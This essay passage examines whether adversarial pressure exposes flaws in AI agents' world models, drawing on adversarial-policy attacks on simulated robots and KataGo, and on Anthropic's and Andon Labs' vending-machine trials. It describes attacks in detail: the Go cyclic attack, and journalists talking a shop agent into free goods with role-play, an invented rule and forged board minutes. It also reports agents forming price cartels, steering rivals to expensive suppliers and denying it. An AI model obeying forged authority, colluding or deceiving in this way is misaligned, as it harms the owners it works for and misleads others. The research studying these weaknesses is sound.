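In Manhattan, a given turn always leads to the same corner, so every *P* is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. An agent with even a slight chance of success at every achievable goal would therefore have to encode the exact street map. The taxi networks do not contradict this, because they could accept only a single destination, not the either-or goals that the theorem requires. They could therefore give good directions even though the map they implied was full of impossible streets.

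Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models the researchers extracted were accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. An agent can therefore fail completely at a particular goal and still have a good model overall. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half.

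Richens and colleagues also show that coping with new goals in a familiar environment takes less knowledge than coping with a new environment. For example, a trading agent in a market where two prices always rise together can plan well without information about which price drives the other, but it needs that information if a rival pushes one of them up directly. The taxi experiment tested only forced turns. Closing a street would have changed the environment, and an agent that handles forced turns well might still fail to find its way after such a change.

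### From a wrong model to a defeat

Under Richens and Everitt's second theorem, low regret implies an accurate model. Equivalently, if the model encoded in an agent's choices is sufficiently wrong, the agent's regret exceeds *δ* under some intervention. This supports only a weak form of premise 2 of the argument about resistance, the claim that detours expose errors. Some disturbance will expose the error, but the theorem doesn't show that a real opponent will find that disturbance, be able to cause it, or do serious harm with it.

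Suppose the driver believes that rain causes a jam 40 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. She will take the bridge as long as *m* is below 0.625, although she should switch to the tunnel at 0.5. She chooses wrongly only between those two values, and never loses more than 2.5 minutes. An opponent would gain nothing by making it rain every day, because she would expect the bridge to take 36 minutes instead of the true 40, and the tunnel is the right choice in either case. To exploit her mistake, the opponent would need to know roughly what she believes and control the weather with some precision.

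A larger error is easier to exploit. If she believed that rain never causes jams, she would take the bridge whatever the forecast. An opponent who could make it rain every day would then delay her by 10 minutes on every trip, without needing any inside knowledge.

Real opponents control only part of the environment. A network's defender can change passwords and disconnect machines but cannot control the attacker's own computers. A rival firm can cut its prices but cannot rewrite the tax code. So an agent with a badly wrong model could win every contest if its errors all concern things the opponent cannot change.

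### Other reasons an agent may lose

It is just as risky to infer from a defeat that a system's world model is wrong. The simplest alternative explanation is that the opponent was stronger. A chess player who knows the rules perfectly still loses to a better player, or to an equal one with twice as much time. Researchers can sometimes rule this out by testing the winner against other opponents. In Go, for instance, amateurs could beat the adversarial policy that had defeated a top program, so the policy cannot have won by being the better player.

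An agent may also lose because somebody deceived or persuaded it. A driver who knows every street may turn back because a man in a police uniform falsely tells her the bridge is shut. Her map is correct, but she has a false belief about today's conditions. Persuasion can work without any false belief. A sales agent that gives a discount because a customer pleaded with it may have predicted the cost exactly. One could object that an accurate world model would also cover people, including the lies they tell, so being fooled would be a modelling error. This is partly a matter of definition, so anyone who blames a defeat on the world model should say whether that model is supposed to include the opponent.

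Corrupted inputs can also make an agent fail. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, studied explicit world models for robots. In these models, an encoder turns a camera image into an internal state, and a predictor estimates how an action would change that state. The researchers call a model accurate if it predicts correctly from clean images, and robust if its predictions stay the same when an image is tampered with but the real situation is unchanged. A model predicts correctly from tampered images if and only if it has both properties, and in principle it can have either without the other. For example, a model that makes the same prediction for every input is perfectly robust but useless. A model can also be right about every clean image and still make serious errors when slightly altered pixels make it start from the wrong state.

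In three simulated control tasks, altered images caused one such model to rate the wrong plan above the right one in 63 to 90 percent of cases. Training the encoder to resist tampering reduced this to between 7 and 15 percent. In a separate test with two other models, training the predictor this way brought little or no improvement. The simulated attacker had full access to the model's weights, which few real opponents have.

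This separation of robustness from accuracy applies only to tampered observations. An agent that loses because of altered images may be entirely right about what its actions do. But Richens and Everitt use "robustness" to mean making good decisions when the environment itself changes, and their theorems tie that closely to accuracy.

Finally, resistance tends to make tasks longer, and agents can lose track of a long task even when they know everything they need. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so it didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns, even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of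 its runs.

The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the more often the models made mistakes in later ones. An opponent who provokes one mistake might therefore cause several more without exploiting any gap in the agent's knowledge. Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly avoided this effect. GPT-5, the best they tested, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, so the problem may matter less for newer agents. The taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues examined, which lost track of its own position, had a similar weakness.

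### A test that separates the explanations

To find out how much of a defeat is due to the model, researchers could run the same task under three conditions: calm, with random obstacles, and with an opponent. Two agents would attempt it under each condition, the one under study and a control that has the true model. The success rates in this table are invented:

| | Calm | Random obstacles | Opponent |
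|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under study | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| Control with the true model | 98% | 94% | 70% |

The agent loses 55 percentage points between the calm condition and the opponent condition, and the control loses 28. Errors in the model cannot explain the control's losses, so those must have other causes, such as the opponent's strength. If the agent also loses 28 points to those causes, and the two effects add, then about 27 of its 55 lost points can be attributed to errors in its model. In the middle column, where the obstacles are random, the agent loses 6 points more than the control. The other 21 of those 27 points appear only when an opponent chooses the obstacles.

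The assumption that the effects add is a strong one. Chess ratings, for example, use odds instead of percentage points. The opponent cuts the control's odds of success from 49 to 1 to 7 to 3, a factor of 21. The same factor would lower the agent's success rate from 90 percent to 30, but it actually scores 35. Measured in odds, the agent's modelling errors did not reduce its success any more under opposition than in calm conditions.

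Comparing the control with the agent directly under opposition avoids this difficulty. The control's success rate is 35 points higher than the agent's against this opponent and 8 points higher in calm conditions. If the two differ only in their models, these gaps are due to the control having the true model.

The control should differ from the agent only in its world model. The true-map control in the taxi experiment represents a perfect navigator, so the network's mistakes in planning or tracking its position count as flaws in its map. A fairer control would be the same agent with a correct map or simulator to consult, much as Sinha and colleagues gave their models the knowledge and the plan. Both agents would need the same observations, time and number of attempts.

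The disturbances have to match as well. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) warns that recovery rates from ordinary runs do not compare agents fairly, because each agent may meet different errors with a different amount of its budget left. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the situation just after a disturbance and starting both agents from there. The random obstacles should also be as numerous and severe as the opponent's. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether an agent did worse against the opponent because its obstacles were cleverly chosen or because they were more numerous or severe.

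An opponent that has practised only against the agent under study will have learned its habits, and will do better against it than against the control for that reason alone. The opponent should therefore practise equally against both. The researchers could detect deception and corrupted inputs by repeating the contest with verified observations and measuring how much the agent's performance recovers.

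Such an experiment also needs a fair number of runs. With 100 runs in each cell of the table, the 27-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and with 400 the margin would be about 7.

Researchers can run this kind of control in a board game or a simulated computer network because the designers know the true rules. Nobody has a true model of a marketplace or a government office, so when an agent loses to people there, researchers have to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

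## Opponents that search for blind spots in game-playing AI

Games provide the cleanest evidence on premise 3, the claim that resistance pushes agents into their errors, because researchers can replay a game thousands of times and meet most of the other conditions of the controlled test described above.

### A robot that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that compete in pairs. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the robots by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so that it stopped learning, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for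 winning.

The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial blocker won 86 percent of 1,000 games, while an ordinary blocker won 47 percent.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with a fixed value, so that the runner could no longer see its opponent. The runner then won 99 percent of its games against the fallen blocker. Against the ordinary blocker, the blinded runner did worse, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47 to 78 percent. The fallen blocker had therefore been winning because the runner responded badly to seeing such an odd opponent, even though the runner's original readings were correct and nobody had tampered with them.

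Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, however. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1 percent of games. The runner lost far more often to a blocker trained to defeat it, which fits the earlier calculation that chance rarely finds blind spots but an opponent searching for them can. The contrast was weaker in a penalty shootout, where random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games.

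The method sometimes failed. In sumo, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the adversarial policy knelt in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other targets the kneeling robot won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent is less able to confuse its target when fewer numbers describe the opponent's body (15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids). But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the result.

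Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got new blockers that won at least as often as the first one. These also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Retraining seems to have ended the runner's confusion but left it unable to get past a physical obstacle.

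### Attacking a frozen copy of KataGo

The robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses may be poor evidence about highly capable systems. The board game Go is a better test, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

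KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. The program then searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing its next move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

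Wang and colleagues could run their copy of KataGo on any position but did not use its internal weights. They trained an adversarial policy against it as follows:

1. They started with a small network with random weights. A copy of KataGo would have been a stronger starting point, but a random network was more likely to explore unusual play and find weaknesses.
2. The network played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
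3. The first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the adversarial policy won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version.
4. After it could beat the newest version, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their attack led KataGo to pass too early when it played without search. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search but failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attack lost every game. They then trained a new adversarial policy against the patched program, which exposed a far more serious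 weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The new attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversarial policy played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the adversarial policy began a small cluster of stones in one quarter of the board, though by ordinary standards the cluster had almost no chance of avoiding capture.

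KataGo's stones closed around the cluster and formed a ring. From move 74, the adversarial policy surrounded this ring from the outside over more than 100 moves, while KataGo, far ahead on points, mostly played elsewhere. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. After that, it could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

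KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of such a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it lost 72 percent. That figure comes from only 50 games, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

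The adversarial policy won despite being the weaker player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. In a month on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank.

### A blind spot in a program that knows the rules

KataGo's search applies the actual rules of Go, so the program has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. The failure is in the network's judgement of how a position will develop, particularly whether a ring-shaped group is safe. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that programs of this type have trouble judging such groups, which are very rare in normal games.

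The researchers checked this by changing the colour of a single stone to break the ring. They chose a position in which this did not affect the winner, the best next move or the safety of any group, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This resembles the compression errors of the taxi networks, which responded differently to two routes that led to the same corner.

Whether KataGo has a fragmented world model depends on how broadly we define the term. Its explicit model of single moves is flawless, but its implicit model of their long-run consequences has a gap. The case is therefore good evidence that opponents can exploit a blind spot, but weaker evidence that the blind spot must come from not knowing how actions change the world.

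In principle, enough search would compensate for the blind spot, because a program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would never misjudge a position. More search also helped in practice. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of them.

But the adversarial policy had also adapted to search. When it beat KataGo playing with ten million visits, the last chance to save the game came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six when KataGo used less search, so KataGo had to search further ahead to find the threat in time. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when the researchers gave it a billion.

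### From a trained policy to a human technique

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the games and learned to use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the same Go server, a version of KataGo run by other people. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits. Other players later used the attack against several more top programs.

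The adversarial policy itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and 4 percent against ELF OpenGo. This was probably in part because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine, however, understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it.

This weakens one objection to the claim about resistance, which is that a defender meets an unfamiliar agent only once and so cannot practise. Someone else may have practised on a similar system and shared what they learned. The objection still holds if nobody has, or if the exploit is too intricate for a person to use.

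### Three attempts to close the gap

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. All three did well against the original attack, so the researchers trained new attacks against each defended program. The last column of this table compares the computing power used to train the attack, including any earlier attack it was developed from, with the power used to train the program it beat.

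| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
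| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attack from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New architecture (not KataGo's own network) | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, Wu began starting about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversarial policy won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo had only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversarial policy won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

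Tseng and colleagues then attacked later networks. One of their adversarial policies found a blind spot unrelated to rings. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The policy set up situations in which KataGo gave away two stones it would have benefited from keeping, and this rule then prevented KataGo from making the capture it needed in return. KataGo gave the stones away even though its network received an input that marked such forbidden moves.

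Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic attack to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91 percent to zero, and the new cyclic attack's fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic attack to the May 2024 network, using less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train that network, and won 75 percent of games.

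**Repeated rounds.** The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attack and training a new attack against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attack but still lost most of its games to the latest one. A separately trained attack won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits of search but only 4 percent when it used 4,096, so the defence did help when KataGo searched more. It also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66 percent of games to the undefended version.

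KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but an adapted cyclic attack beat it in 78 percent of games even when it used 65,536.

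The attack had used more than four times as much computing power as this young program, though most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. Stronger evidence comes from the original attack, which won 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits without having played it before, something no beginner could do by playing well. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore shapes that neither side builds.

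The different cyclic attacks look much alike to a human, and a player can defeat them all the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this virtually every time. KataGo instead seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it trained on.

In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Their results show that the weakness remained after 17 months of training against it, but not how vulnerable the networks of 2025 and 2026 are.

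### What it cost to find the blind spot

The original cyclic attack would have taken about 2,220 days, or six years, to compute on a single V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised their estimate of KataGo's training computing, which lowers the share to 10 percent. An earlier version of the attack had already won 94 percent of its games with about half as much computing.

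The adversarial policy needed about a million games, and it lost most of the early ones. This was feasible because a loss used up only computing time, KataGo never changed in response, and every game ended with a clear result. A company that is losing customers to an AI system would lose too many of them if it needed that many attempts to find the system's weakness.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler disruptive strategies, such as playing random legal moves, filling in the edge of the board and mirroring KataGo's moves. None had much success once KataGo had even four visits. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched systematically for weaknesses in a football-playing program by varying the situation from which play began.

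Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited this weakness, although people, including professionals, had been playing against KataGo since 2019. KataGo had also trained on some 57 million self-play games. Its opponent was trying to win every one of them, but had the same blind spot and so could not exploit it. Human players did not share the blind spot, but they were trying to play good Go, which rarely produces a ring.

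KataGo therefore supports only half of the argument about resistance. A program can be far better than any human and still have a gap that a beginner does not, so success, even against strong opponents, is poor evidence that an agent has no serious blind spots. But the opponents' determination and skill alone did not expose the gap. The history of KataGo counts against Premise 3 for opponents who resist in the usual ways, though the premise holds for those who can practise against a copy of the agent or learn from somebody who has.

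### Anti-computer chess

Some blind spots are broad enough for people to find through ordinary play. Chess programs of the 1970s calculated short exchanges of pieces well but planned poorly over dozens of moves. Strong players learned to keep the position closed, with locked pawns and few captures available, and build an attack slowly. David Levy, an international master, relied on this style in 1978 when he beat Chess 4.7 and won a ten-year-old bet that no computer would defeat him in a match.

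These anti-computer tactics worked for about 25 years, though less and less reliably. The program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989, but Garry Kasparov still won a game from a locked position against X3D Fritz in 2003. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz without winning a game, and top players largely gave up matches against computers.

Faster computers and better search had let the programs calculate further ahead, while programmers improved how the programs evaluated closed positions and steered them away from openings that led to such positions. The human player also had to complete a long manoeuvre without a tactical mistake, against programs that exploited mistakes more and more reliably. In Go, more search has also reduced the cyclic weakness, but the five positions on which KataGo failed at a billion visits suggest that faster hardware alone will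 not remove it.

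## People and rivals against language-model agents

Beating an early chess program took a strong player and a plan lasting dozens of moves. A language model that runs a shop is easier to attack because its customers can write to it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop and let people try to outwit it. They nicknamed the agent Claudius.

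### The first office trial

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

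The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees talked it into handing out discount codes, which others used to argue down the prices it had quoted them. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube, a dense block of metal that had become an office craze. Its largest loss came when it bought many of these cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

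Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with pressure. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when a six-pack sells for $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made money, so excessive eagerness to please can't explain the mistake. The agent also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

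The discounts are harder to interpret. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It seems to have understood the objection but failed to act on it when the next customer asked, although it may have agreed only to please the employee. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

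### Newer models and a supervisor

A second report under the same name, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the next phase, in which the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent also got a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. A third agent sold custom clothing. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

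One of the most effective changes was to force the agent to follow a procedure. Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

The supervisor, Cash, helped less. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots, much like KataGo and the copies of itself it trained against.

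Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so it is unclear how much the agent itself had improved. The employees had also begun to tire of haggling, so the agent faced less resistance on price as it got better at its job.

During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, a staff member claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which an employee called Mihir had suggested, and Claudius believed this without evidence. When the staff member proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in and restore Cash.

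Claudius believed the false vote count out of simple credulity. But it also confused choosing a name for an office with choosing a person to fill it, an error one would expect from a fragmented model of institutions. It may have known how each kind of vote works and still lost track of which one it was holding.

Another episode suggests a gap in the model. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. A contract to fix the price of onions months in advance is weaker evidence. Both agents were ready to sign it until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, but many human shopkeepers would not have known that either.

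### Forged papers in a newsroom

Anthropic then installed a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal for three weeks, starting in mid-November 2025, to test the agent against people outside the company. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, described the test in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also ran.

The Journal first got the older version, with Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing somebody's identity in the chat and must stop charging for goods.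 He had made up the rule, but the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week, Anthropic brought in the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new pair ended the free promotion and, for a while, turned down price cuts and special orders. Long then returned with forged documents. One presented the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. Another was the minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, with people from the chat listed as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, the two agents discussed it, and Cash accepted the board's decision, so everything became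 free again.

The invented rule and the forged minutes were detours that changed whom the agents thought they had to obey. Barry's rule put the customers' employer in charge of the shop's prices, and Long's minutes put a board above the chief executive. Costs, stock and customers stayed the same, and the agents could still have made a profit by continuing to charge.

The agents correctly understood that a board outranks a chief executive, and obeying the minutes would have been right if the minutes had been genuine. But they missed that a board's decision does not usually come to managers from a customer who stands to get free snacks. A manager who received it that way would ask the owners before acting on it.

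Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that the agent's context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once) may have filled up. A model with a crowded window can lose track of its goals, which might explain why the agent gave in after 140 messages about the Soviet Union. This explanation is less convincing for the forged minutes, which gave the agents a direct reason to drop their goal. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells.

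The newsroom case is stronger evidence than Go that resistance pushes agents into their errors. KataGo's attackers needed a copy of the program and about a million games, while the journalists succeeded within days without either. They already knew what kinds of documents carry authority in a company, and a failed attempt had no consequences for them. When the second version resisted ordinary haggling, Long changed her method, much as the Go researchers trained new attacks after each repair. But Anthropic had invited the journalists to break the machine, and few ordinary customers would spend hours trying to get free snacks or risk forging company documents.

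### A simulated year with and without rivals

Simulations allow fairer comparisons because the same model can run the same shop many times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine over very long periods. Every model had some runs that went wrong, even though no one was trying to make it fail. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. Running out of memory did not seem to be the cause, since the failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up.

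Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and adds more obstacles. Suppliers may overcharge the agent, offer one deal and deliver another, or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds, so even the single-agent version includes opposition. In the Arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or make agreements, but each is scored only on its own money.

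The most direct comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which tested three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026. Each model ran alone six times, and the three then played against each other in four Arena games. The table gives the average final balance.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
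| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

With rivals, all three ended the year with far less money than GPT-6 Sol made alone, but none came close to bankruptcy. The falls are poor evidence of faulty world models, because a shopkeeper who understood the market perfectly would also earn less with two competitors nearby. GPT-6 Sol had the largest fall and still won three of the four games. Without a control given the simulation's true rules, we can't tell how much of each agent's fall came from errors in its world model. Some of the differences may also be noise. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives error margins of about $1,000 to $2,100 for the top models, so Opus 5.5's fall of $1,141 could be chance.

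Success in solo runs does not always carry over to competition. In solo runs, Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. TechFeed reports that in an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The gap between the first two was small, but Opus 5 had lost its clear solo lead.

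These agents had human pseudonyms that concealed which model ran each machine, but not that their rivals were AI systems. A rival therefore could not prepare an attack on a known weakness of, say, Claude. A rival is also not quite an opponent in the strict sense, because its goal is to make money and another agent's failure is useful only as a means to that. Sometimes it gains more by helping its competitors keep prices high.

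Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to agree on prices, and also sent them to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

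When rivals collude, an agent can make a good profit in the Arena without facing much resistance. The September games are a better test because the three models did not collude. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

### Mistaken about business, or eager to please

The agents in the office and newsroom may have failed because they had a fragmented model of business and institutions, or because training had left them too ready to please people and believe what they were told. Other explanations for a defeat, such as a stronger opponent, matter less here, since snack customers had little power over the shop except through what they told the agent.

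Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI agents at technology companies. None of the machines had made a meaningful profit. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs put the loss on that deal at $49,000. It describes its agents as very eager to please, but also blames their poor understanding of what is reasonable for a small vending business.

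Later events favour the first of these explanations. When somebody asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that its orders would cost about $493,345 to fill, against revenue of $40, and asked Andon Labs for help. It could do the calculation but had not done it until someone asked. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped keep them on track. Such a reminder contains no new information about business, so where it works, the agent must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

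However, an agent with a fragmented world model might also answer a question about costs correctly but ignore the same costs when talking to a customer. Quizzing the agent separately on company law would therefore not show whether its world model is fragmented, even if it answered every question correctly.

A better experiment would change who benefits from the deception. Suppose a customer showed the agent forged minutes in which the board doubled every price. If the agent gave in to Long mainly because it tends to please people, that tendency would give it no reason to accept these minutes, and it should question them more often. If it does not know how real board decisions arrive, it should obey both sets of minutes equally readily. The researchers would have to make the two forgeries look equally official and include some genuine instructions to check that the agent was not refusing everything.

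The agent could accept both forgeries because it has a poor model of authority or because it readily believes documents in general, and this test would not distinguish the two. Researchers could then give the agent a correct account of who may change prices and how to confirm an order with the owners. If it then rejected the forgeries, it had probably lacked that knowledge. If it could explain the procedure but still accepted the minutes without checking, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation. The test should leave the agent free to skip the check, because a compulsory procedure would restrain a gullible agent as well as an ignorant one. The success of compulsory procedures in the second office trial therefore fits either explanation.

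One failure in the Arena is much easier to classify. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 charged well above its competitors' prices for a Coke, although customers there nearly always choose the cheapest option. When sales stopped, it refused to lower the price and wrote about "premium positioning". No one had told it to do this, and the decision pleased no one. The agent had a mistaken idea of its customers and kept it despite contrary evidence, the habit Upreti and colleagues warned about. Competition made the mistake much more expensive because customers could buy the same drink from the next machine.

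### How far newer models have changed

Some models released after 2025 were still credulous. In the same tests, from May 2026, Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". According to a post reproduced in Backlist, a collection of links, the document Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among the model's failings.

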